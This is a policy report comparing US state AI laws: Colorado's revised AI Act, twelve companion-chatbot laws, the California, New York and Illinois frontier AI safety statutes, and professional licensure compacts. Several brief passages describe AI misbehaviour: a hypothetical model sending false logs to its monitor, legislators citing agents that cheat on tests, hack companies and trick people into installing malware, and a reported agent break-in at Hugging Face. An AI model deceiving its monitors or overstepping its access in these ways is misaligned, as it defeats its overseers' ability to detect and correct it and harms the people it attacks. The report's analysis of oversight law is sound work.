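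In Connecticut, where the model began, the House never voted on the 2024 bill because Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had told reporters he would veto it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposed such bills. A 2025 version also failed, and California legislators let a similar bill die that year.

The first Texas bill, HB 1709, went further than Colorado's act. It covered "distributors" that sell AI systems and added decisions about transportation and home utilities, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* (2025). Its sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, replaced it with a narrower bill, HB 149, which became law in June 2025. That law bans AI systems built for certain harmful purposes, such as intentional unlawful discrimination, and leaves out the impact assessments. MultiState concluded that no state enacted the Colorado model in 2025.

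Sponsors had also changed the test for which systems were covered. For example, a software score might make up about a third of a hiring decision. A Massachusetts bill would have covered the score because it could "materially influence" the decision. Colorado's act covered systems capable of altering the outcome, which probably included the score. Maryland's bill applied only if the software was the "principal basis" for the decision, so the employer would have had no duties.

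The definition of AI varied much less. Most state bills, including Colorado's, used almost the same sentence, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had published in 2019. Legislators also copied Colorado's list of exempt technologies, such as calculators, firewalls and spell-checkers. Every state could borrow the OECD's definition because it does not impose any particular duty.

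### Delay and replacement

Colorado legislators could not agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, so Polis put the act on the agenda of a special session that August. In *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Colorado Sun reporter Taylor Dolven said that 127 groups had paid lobbyists to work on the act. Many of the groups came from technology and health care, including Google, Verizon, PayPal and Amazon. Dolven's colleague Jesse Paul said the lobbyists never formed the usual coalitions because each industry wanted something different.

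The biggest dispute was over liability. Robert Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, offered a bill that would have cut some reporting duties but made AI developers share liability for discrimination with the companies using their tools. Technology companies then decided they preferred the original act with a delay, and legislators moved its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, after a federal court had paused enforcement in xAI's lawsuit. Legislators introduced *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14 with what CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* called broad bipartisan support. The new law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower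 Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty, though existing discrimination law applies to both companies |
| Risk programs, impact assessments, yearly reviews | Required | Dropped |
| Notice to the person affected | Required | Required, with an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome |
| Correcting data and human review | Required | Required, with review where "commercially reasonable" |
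| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| What the law covers | "High-risk" AI, using the OECD-style definition | "Automated decision-making technology," with no definition of AI |

Colorado thus abandoned the definition it shared with other states but kept most of the list of exempt technologies. The new act's test is whether a system "materially influences" a decision, the phrase used in the 2025 Massachusetts bill. Colorado's drafters may have taken the phrase from that bill or come up with it themselves.

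The new act is stricter than Workday's draft because its definition names ranking and scoring as kinds of influence, which closes the "controlling factor" loophole. It also requires a human reviewer to have the training and authority to overrule the software and not to default to its output, so an employee who approves everything would not satisfy the act.

Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, had warned against settling for transparency, because a notice does little for people who lose a job or a loan to an algorithm if nobody is liable (Bloomberg Government, *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback*, 2025). The replacement law partly addresses this concern. A court hearing a discrimination case must divide fault between the developer and the company using the system, and neither can use a contract to shift its share to the other. But the person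 must still discover the discrimination, which the 2024 act's yearly reviews might have revealed.

### What Connecticut kept

Lamont signed Connecticut's law, SB 5, on June 2, 2026, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026). It regulates automated decisions only in employment, one of the many areas the Colorado model covers. From October 2027, before such a system contributes to a decision, employers must tell applicants and workers that they use it and what it is for. After a rejection, they must explain the main reasons and let the person examine and correct data obtained from other sources, according to Kelley Drye (2026).

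Connecticut also kept more of the original purpose than Colorado did. SB 5 makes it a discriminatory practice to use an automated employment process that has the effect of discriminating. Courts may consider whether the employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test but does not require them to.

Maroney had said in September 2025 that states trying to imitate Colorado might narrow their bills in 2026, either to one industry or to transparency. SB 5 did some of both and also contained rules for companion chatbots.

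### Twelve chatbot laws

New York and California enacted the first companion-chatbot laws in 2025. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed on October 13, had seven sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington were the first to follow in 2026.

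The table draws mainly on *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). "Relationship" means the law covers chatbots with human-like traits that keep up a relationship over several conversations. "Any conversation" means it covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions such as business tools.

| State and date enacted | Chatbots covered | Telling users it is an AI | Self-harm protocol | Extra rules for minors |
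|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Relationship | Repeated every 3 hours | Yes | None until October 2026 |
| California, October 2025 | Relationship | Yes, and every 3 hours for minors | Yes | Yes, and stricter from September 2026 |
| Oregon, by April 2026 | Relationship | Yes | Yes, with further steps based on clinical practice | Yes |
| Washington, by April 2026 | Relationship | Repeated every 3 hours, and the chatbot may never claim to be human | Yes | Yes |
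| Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, by June 2026 | Any conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Connecticut, June 2026 | Any conversation | At the start, then hourly | Yes, and for risk of violence | Bans chatbots that could foreseeably cause listed harms |
| Colorado, by June 2026 | Any conversation | Yes | Yes, with further steps for repeated warnings | Yes, with a duty to estimate age |
| Georgia, by June 2026 | Relationship | Yes | Yes, with further steps for repeated warnings | Yes, with age checks where there is a risk of sexual content |
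| Rhode Island, by June 2026 | Relationship | Yes | Yes | None |
| Hawaii, by July 2026 | Relationship, with no exception for business tools | Yes | Yes, using evidence-based methods | Yes |

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, found the twelve laws "more alike than they are different." All twelve hold the company that offers the chatbot to the public responsible, regardless of who trained the underlying model. They also require disclosure and a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help.

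The laws differ most in which products they cover. Iowa's law would cover a homework helper that talks like a person but forgets each conversation, while Oregon's probably would not. Even specialists disagree on how to group the laws. Eichen and Leong put four states in the broadest group, while Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut, whose definition does appear to be that broad.

Similar duties alone are weak evidence that states copied each other. The three-hour reminder is better evidence, because New York, California and Washington all use that interval, as did a Pennsylvania bill, and nothing about chatbots makes it the natural choice.

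Enforcement also differs. Users can sue for a minimum sum in Oregon and Washington, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and for $1,000 per violation in California. In Connecticut, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for breaches of the general rules. Violations of the state's rules on minors carry penalties of up to $25,000 each, and users or their parents can sue. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 on how a company can show that it took "reasonable measures" to protect minors. Tobey and colleagues expect that courts and regulators elsewhere might consult the proposed rules, because no other state had comparable guidance.

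### California and New York move on

The first two states to enact rules rewrote them within about a year. California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Companies must assess risks and carry out independent child-safety audits. By default, chatbots must limit minors to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and parents can change those settings, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill.

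New York instead barred 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, in a law Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28. Companies must verify users' ages and then delete the age data, LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the law does not make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

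A company can probably obey both laws by auditing its chatbot for California and removing the banned features for New York. But a legislator elsewhere who wants to copy the leading states must now choose between two quite different laws and an older one that is cheaper to comply with than either.

### Which explanations fit

**Federal policy** cannot explain why the two groups of laws began to diverge. Youngkin vetoed the Virginia bill before House Republicans proposed the 2025 moratorium, and Lamont threatened his veto a year before Youngkin's. New York and California enacted chatbot laws before Trump's December 2025 order promised to spare state rules on child safety. That promise may later have helped chatbot laws in Republican states such as Idaho and Nebraska. Federal pressure may also have encouraged the move toward narrower bills, as Michelle Maldonado, the Virginia bill's sponsor,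 suggested: "I'm not intimidated, but we also have to be practical."

Party explains only part of the pattern. No Republican-run state enacted the Colorado model, while Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska all enacted chatbot laws. But Democrats also stopped the Colorado model in Connecticut and California, and Colorado's own Democrats could not agree on it. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, disliked how legislators had written it. In California, the chatbot issue became less partisan over time. SB 243 had only Democratic sponsors, but the Senate later passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026).

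Without a governor's veto, Virginia would have had the second such law. But vetoes don't explain why legislators in California and Texas dropped the model before it reached a governor. Newsom also vetoed a stricter chatbot bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. Vetoes put objections into effect, and the objections to the Colorado model were mostly about cost.

**Public attention** fits both cases well. When a child dies after using a chatbot, the public can learn the child's name, hear from the family and sometimes read the transcript. Hochul read from a mother's letter when signing the New York law. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, may never learn that software was involved. Attention could also explain why several chatbot laws let users sue, which Colorado's act does not. But nobody has measured public attention to the two issues in each state, so this explanation rests on anecdotes.

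**The number of industries affected** may also help explain the difference. Colorado's act covered banks, hospitals, landlords, schools and nearly every large employer, and their lobbyists wanted different things. Most chatbot laws exempt business tools, which gave far fewer companies a reason to object.

The difference in **complexity** also fits this pattern. A chatbot operator can add a notice and a crisis referral without asking anyone else for information. Colorado's act required the developer and the company using the system to exchange documents and share responsibility for the result, and the August negotiations broke down largely over how to divide that responsibility.

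Attention, breadth and complexity all favored chatbot rules over Colorado's act, so comparing the two cannot show which mattered most. Comparing individual provisions is more informative, because the same legislators often kept one duty and dropped another. Colorado's replacement act covers seven of the original eight areas, all but legal services, and it passed easily once legislators removed the assessments and the duty of care. Breadth alone therefore did not doom the 2024 act, though the replacement also gives hospitals, insurers and lenders generous exemptions.

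The 2024 act's short provision on disclosing AI to consumers supports the same conclusion. It applied to more businesses than the high-risk rules did because it covered any AI system meant to talk to consumers, and all twelve chatbot laws now contain a version of it. Notices about automated hiring have also spread, though only to Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut, without the attention that chatbots have drawn. So a duty that costs businesses little can spread across many industries without a scandal to prompt it.

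SB 1119 is the reverse case, a demanding rule on a subject the public cares about. California passed it with no votes against it in the Senate, so public attention can help get a demanding requirement through at least one legislature with a large staff. Attention probably matters more than complexity if other states adopt the audits in 2027, and less if they adopt only the time limits and notices.

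## How closely the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws match

The three frontier AI laws clearly draw on one another, whereas it is hard to tell how far the twelve states that now impose similar duties on companion chatbots copied one another. New York legislators rewrote their RAISE Act in 2026 so that it largely repeats California's SB 53 of 2025. Illinois legislators then combined the two and added a yearly audit. Matching state laws should be more likely to produce a single standard for frontier AI than in other areas, because the frontier laws cover only a handful of companies and their sponsors know one another.

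So far only California's law is in force. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois duties on frameworks and audits start a year later.

### From a vetoed bill to three statutes

California's law, SB 53, grew out of a much stricter one that state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024, SB 1047. That bill would have put duties on computing providers and auditors as well as AI developers, and required a "kill switch" for dangerous models. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the kill switch one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener used SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, and a California State Assembly committee analysis called the new bill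 "much narrower than its predecessor."

Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group, sponsored SB 53 with Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). In July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on September 29 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

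New York's legislature had passed its own frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that June, before SB 53 reached its final form. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that legislators would enact the following year, a common practice in New York. Gounardes introduced the rewrite on January 8, 2026, and Bores carried the Assembly version. Hochul signed the rewrite on March 27, citing alignment with California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

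The rewrite repealed the whole article that the 2025 act had created and put a new one in its place. These were the main changes:

| | RAISE Act as legislators passed it in June 2025 | RAISE Act after the 2026 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers had the most duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train a model | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No rule |
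| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after enactment | January 1, 2027 |

The original terms of New York's RAISE Act appear in MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* and *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* covers the amendments.

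To match California, New York dropped the one rule that could have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The rule was weak because it left the developer to judge the risk, but nothing in the California or Illinois statutes replaces it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and none of the three state laws does.

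New York kept its 72-hour deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law, with power to write regulations. Large developers pay for the office and must tell it who owns them.

Illinois legislators had several bills to choose from in the 2025–2026 session. The *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), HB 4799, closely copied SB 53. It called for an "ILCompute" where SB 53 had called for a public computing cluster named CalCompute. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, by Representative Daniel Didech, covered both frontier models and chatbots and already included outside audits. Another bill would have accepted a developer's safety protocol if the developer agreed to be bound by the European Union's rules for AI models.

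The bill that passed was SB 315, which Mary Edly-Allen sponsored in the Senate and Didech in the House. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, the House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group behind California's law, helped shape the bill.

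Illinois's main addition is the audit requirement. Similar requirements failed in California and New York, where they met fierce opposition, according to CSIS. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which probably helped. Supporters wanted to stop relying on developers' word. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition said the law "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure," according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

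TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That seems overstated, because the auditor mostly checks whether the company has done what the act and its own framework require. Wisor worries instead that a company could follow a poor framework, pass the audit and still release a risky model. The act bars a developer from hiring an auditor with a financial stake in the developer or tying the auditor's pay to the result, but the developer still picks the auditor.

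### Signs of copying

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the official text of SB 53, opens with findings about the benefits and dangers of AI. The New York State Senate (2026) rewrite repeats many of them. Both describe their own state as "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research." Both list potential advances in medicine and "wildfire forecasting and prevention," though New York changed "climate science" to "climate modeling." New York left out California's finding that whistleblower protections are important, and its new article has no whistleblower section.

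Illinois's enacted law has no findings, but an earlier Illinois General Assembly bill text contained California's, with "General Assembly" where California had "Legislature."

Shared drafting mistakes are even better evidence of copying, because two drafting offices are unlikely to make the same ones independently. In New York, a large frontier developer must file a statement listing who owns it. Partway through, the section switches from calling the company a developer to calling it an "owner," a term the article never defines. It also mentions a "large frontier model," which is also undefined. Both mistakes reappear in the matching section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). "Owner" may be left over from an older statute that New York's drafters adapted.

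The studies that found little copying between states covered bills only through 2025, so they could not have included the New York rewrite or the Illinois act.

### Where the three laws agree and differ

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same, with exemptions for university research | Same as California |
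| Large frontier developer | Also has over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers, on ten topics, with yearly review | Same ten topics | Same ten topics, from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Critical safety incident | Four categories | Same four | Same four |
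| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Ownership filing and fee | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
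| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

A startup with $60 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model and report critical safety incidents in all three states, but it doesn't need a framework, an audit or an ownership filing. A company with $600 million in revenue and the same model has every duty in the table.

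The laws match best on definitions and frameworks, where mistakes have the worst consequences. A large developer can write one framework covering all ten topics and publish it once. These topics include how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects model weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does), and how it handles risks from using a model internally.

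Whistleblower protection differs more than the table shows. California and Illinois both bar retaliation against employees who work on critical safety incidents and report a specific danger, and both require large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. California lets an employee who wins a retaliation case recover attorney's fees, and it makes the company prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois instead extended its general whistleblower statute to cover violations of the new act.

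### One incident, four recipients

A developer must report an event that falls into one of these categories:

- someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

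A catastrophe here means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a model working inside the company has been sending false logs to the system that monitors it. Nobody was testing for this, and the engineers reasonably believe the behavior makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

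| Deadline | Where the company must report |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m., only if death or serious injury is imminent | An appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency (all three states) |
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency agency and its attorney general |
| Tuesday, March 16 | California's Office of Emergency Services |

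All three states require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description, and their reporting systems must also record whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company could therefore write one report by Thursday, send it to all four offices, and amend it later if it learns more. California's 15-day deadline makes little difference to a company that must also report to the other two states.

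The deadlines are less uniform than they look because the laws count them from different moments. In Illinois, the 72 hours run from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under New York's text, they run from either that moment or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Suppose a company had enough information for a reasonable belief more than 72 hours before it formally concluded that an incident had occurred. It would already be late in Illinois, but it could argue that it had another 72 hours in New York. New York's office could settle by regulation which moment applies. California counts from "discovering" the incident, but the law does not define "discovering."

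A company that reported to none of the three states could owe up to $1 million in each for a first violation. The maximum total of $3 million is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large category. The startup in the earlier example must also report, but the penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large frontier developers.

All three states use the same definition, so it has the same gaps in each. If nobody was hurt when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the damage stayed below $1 billion, only the category on deception could cover the break-in, and only if the agents had misled OpenAI to get past its controls. If each state had written its own definition, the gaps might have differed, and a company might have had to report the break-in to at least one state.

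The states might not share incident reports with each other. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities," which could include regulators in California or Ohio. California and Illinois list the federal government and their own state institutions as permitted recipients, but not other states. Legislators could fix this with a short amendment. For now, each office may have to judge an incident without knowing what the other offices have asked the company.

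### When a federal rule can stand in for a state one

The interoperability clauses, which let compliance with a federal standard count toward a state duty, follow the same basic procedure in all three laws, according to Morrison Foerster:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the conditions in the state's statute.
2. A developer that wants to rely on the federal standard declares this to the agency.
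3. The state then treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duties, for as long as it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer breaches the federal standard, it has also violated state law, so the state's attorney general can sue.

Federal standards don't have to come from Congress, because guidance documents also qualify. If the Commerce Department's AI center published voluntary guidance on incident reports, California could designate it. A company that declared it would follow the guidance would then break California law if it stopped without first withdrawing that declaration.

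The states differ in how much a federal standard can replace:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | The agency may designate a standard by regulation | The agency may designate a standard by regulation | The agency must list qualifying standards on its website |
| What the federal standard must contain | Incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to the state's | Same | The same for incident reporting, plus equivalent protection against catastrophic risk and equivalent audits |
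| State duties it can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |

Illinois's clause offers developers the most relief, but it applies either in full or not at all. A federal law that required excellent incident reports but not audits would satisfy California and New York on incident reports and give developers no relief in Illinois.

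The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have displaced the three laws, but it shows how this could go wrong if Congress enacted only its safety duties and left state law alone. The draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, so California could probably designate the federal standard. To do the same, New York and Illinois would have to call 15 days substantially equivalent to 72 hours, which would be hard to justify. If Illinois could not, it would have to reject the whole federal standard, even though the draft required audits twice as often as Illinois does and required federally licensed firms to do them. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft also left deceptive behavior out of its definition of an incident, which would give all three states another reason to refuse.

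The clauses would reduce duplication only if federal drafters matched the strictest state's requirements or state officials interpreted "substantially equivalent" loosely. Each state's officials would decide separately, so they could reach three different conclusions about the same federal law.

### Frontier bills elsewhere

No other state had enacted a similar framework requirement by mid-2026. CSIS compared two pending bills. Michigan's HB 4668 would require outside audits, as Illinois's law does, but was not close to approval. Massachusetts's S 2630 would only require developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators, as California's law does.

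Virginia legislators considered licensing private organizations to check developers' safety practices, then settled for SB 384, which directs a legislative commission to study the idea. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection.

CSIS concludes that the strictest proposals have failed while moderate ones that mirror industry practice have become law. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act fit that pattern. Illinois's audit requirement is a partial exception, since it failed twice as an addition to moderate bills and then passed with hardly any opposition. Companies seem to have become more willing to accept audits between 2025 and 2026, so Michigan's proposed audit requirement could still pass.

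New York legislators were trying to add to their law before it took effect. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced S 10373 (New York State Senate, 2026), which would require outside verification. Another Senate bill, S 10456, would have the state's new office set minimum standards for safety frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. Those standards would restore, in a different form, some of what New York gave up to match California, and would go beyond anything in the Illinois act.

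### What the sponsors coordinate

In their September 2026 letter to the AI labs, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes, Didech, Edly-Allen and Wiener cited reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

The sponsors wanted the labs to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could independently verify. It was meant to hold back the race for more capable systems until work on alignment and safety had caught up. The sponsors said the framework should not replace action by states, Congress or other countries.

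None of the three states' laws requires developers to agree on joint limits. Each law makes a developer describe its own approach to risk, and no developer has to slow down because a competitor is behind on safety. The laws could still give such an agreement some force, because all three penalize a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework. If OpenAI and Anthropic wrote joint limits into their frameworks, an attorney general could sue whichever company broke them. But the company could avoid this by changing its framework first, because the laws require only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

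Bores and colleagues used the statement to coordinate pressure on the labs, not legislation. They did not promise to keep their three texts aligned, amend them together or accept a common incident form. Five sponsors could not bind their legislatures to that, but they could introduce the same amendment in all three states in the same month, which would test coordination much better than a joint letter.

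### How much of preemption's work the laws do

A preemptive federal law can remove conflicting state rules, set one rule, bind states that object, and stop states from departing from it later. The three state laws do some of these things more fully than others.

The California, New York and Illinois laws do not conflict. A large developer can obey all three by reporting incidents within 72 hours, filing its ownership details, protecting whistleblowers and hiring an auditor. The remaining duplication is mostly in the filings. But the three states could not remove a conflicting rule if a fourth state passed one.

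The three laws come close to setting one rule for the largest companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and, like Crowell & Moring, describes them as in effect a national compliance standard. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 40 percent of the US AI market and 20 percent of the population. The exact share matters little, because a frontier developer would be very unlikely to give up even California alone. The shared rule is mostly about disclosure, and each company still decides what to commit to in its own framework.

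States that object can still do nothing, but from 2028 their residents will be able to read the redacted audit reports that Illinois requires developers to publish.

The laws are weakest at keeping the states aligned over time. New York replaced its law within months of enacting it, which brought it closer to California's, but later changes could easily move the laws apart. New York's office may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without a vote of the legislature. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether the state should update its definition of a frontier model. Illinois's emergency agency does not have to recommend changes until 2029. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷ operations and the others kept 10²⁶, a company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer be covered by California's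 law but would remain subject to the other two.

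## What existing compacts have achieved and what an AI safety compact would need

The three frontier AI laws could diverge as soon as one legislature or agency changes its rules, and a compact should prevent that. States have run compacts for nurses since 2000, physicians since 2017 and psychologists since 2020. These compacts show how fast states join, which states refuse and how much changes afterward.

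### Who joined, and how fast

Under the nurse compact, a nurse who lives in a member state can use one license to work in all the others, in person or by phone or video. The other licensure compacts work similarly. The counts below include a few territories and, for some professions, the District of Columbia.

| Compact | Text ready | Took effect | Began operating | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
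| Nurses, original text | 1998 | 2000 | 2000 | About 12 after two years, 25 by 2016 |
| Nurses, revised text | 2015 | July 2017, with 26 states | January 2018 | 39 in December 2021, 43 since November 2024 |
| Physicians | 2014 | 2015 | 2017 | 9 in 2015, 44 in August 2025 |
| Psychologists | 2015 | 2019, with 7 states | 2020 | 43 in August 2025 |
| Physician assistants | 2022 | 2024, with 7 states | Early 2027 (projected) | 19 in August 2025, 20 by early 2026 |

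Most of the nurse compact's dates come from the *Nurse Licensure Compact Commission Annual Report* by ICNLCA, the compact's commission. The report also reprints the Council of State Governments' membership counts for the other professions. GlobeNewswire carried the announcement of the nurse compact's 39th member, and NCCPA's *PA Licensure Compact Marks Another Year of Progress with 20 Member States* gives the projection for physician assistants.

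By 2013 few new states were joining the original nurse compact, partly because it did not require criminal background checks, so the state nursing boards' association, NCSBN, wrote a stricter version. Each member's legislature then had to pass the new text. Twenty-six states did so in about two years, but Rhode Island, which had belonged to the original compact, did not until June 2023.

The commission can fix smaller differences by itself. Nurses who moved between member states used to have 30 to 90 days to apply for a new license, depending on the state. In 2024 the commission adopted a 60-day rule for every member without needing a vote from any legislature. An AI compact would need a slow route for its basic duties and a quick one for details.

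### The states that stayed out

Nine states had not joined the nurse compact by January 2025, according to NCSBN's *The Nurse Licensure Compact (NLC) Celebrates Milestone Anniversary in 2025* (2025): Alaska, California, Hawaii, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New York and Oregon. The compact still had 43 members in 2026, 41 of them states. After a quarter of a century, the oldest licensure compact covers only about 70 percent of Americans.

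In August 2025, states could join compacts for 17 professions. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, California and New York had joined none, and Illinois had joined two, for physicians and psychologists. Alabama, Colorado, Kansas and Nebraska had each joined 14.

Unions are a large part of the reason. Opponents in California argue that the nurse compact eliminates local jobs and lowers training standards to those of the least strict member, according to Working Nurse's *Nursing & Healthcare News*. They also object that only a nurse's home state can discipline the nurse's multistate license, although other states can bar the nurse from practicing within their borders. In New York, Governor Hochul has repeatedly proposed including the compact in the state budget, but legislators have left it out.

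Union opposition doesn't fully explain California's resistance to compacts. In 2020, a California senate committee considered compact bills for nurses and for physical therapists. The California Nurses Association was the only group to formally oppose the nursing bill, and nobody formally opposed the physical therapy bill, but five Democrats voted against both, the California Globe reported. California legislators may dislike letting a joint commission set professional standards. If so, they would probably object to an AI commission too, since most frontier developers are based in their state.

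### What the nurse compact changed

DePasquale and Stange (2016), in *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation*, tested whether joining the nurse compact led a state's nurses to work more or to work across state lines. They used census surveys of 1.8 million health workers, about 38 percent of them nurses, from 1990 to 2012. States joined in different years, so they could compare nurses in states that had joined with those in states that had not.

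That comparison alone could mislead, because a state might join when its whole health sector is changing. They therefore also compared nurses with physicians, medical assistants and other health workers whom the compact did not cover. Suppose employment rose by 2 percentage points among nurses in states that joined and by 1 point among nurses elsewhere. The compact would seem to have added 1 point. But if other health workers in the joining states had also gained 1 point more than their counterparts elsewhere, the estimated effect would be zero.

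With 95 percent confidence, the compact changed the share of nurses in the labor force by between −0.6 and +0.6 percentage points and their employment by between −0.8 and +0.8 points. But nurses in member states spent 3.6 percent longer traveling to work.

Most nurses live too far from a state line to commute across one, so DePasquale and Stange also studied 189 border counties, where the compact should matter most. About 1.2 percent of health workers there worked in a different member state. The compact raised the share of nurses doing so by at most 0.16 percentage points and may have lowered it. Two narrower versions of the border analysis found that nurses worked 0.9 to 1.7 more hours a week, but the main one did not.

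Marquiss's 2021 Vanderbilt University dissertation, *An Empirical Assessment of Occupational Licensing Reforms in the Healthcare Sector*, found that the compact lowered nurses' employment and wages but made it easier for them to move between member states. DePasquale and Stange also found no increase in the number of nurses at work. Their results on moving differ from Marquiss's, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect on young, mobile nurses.

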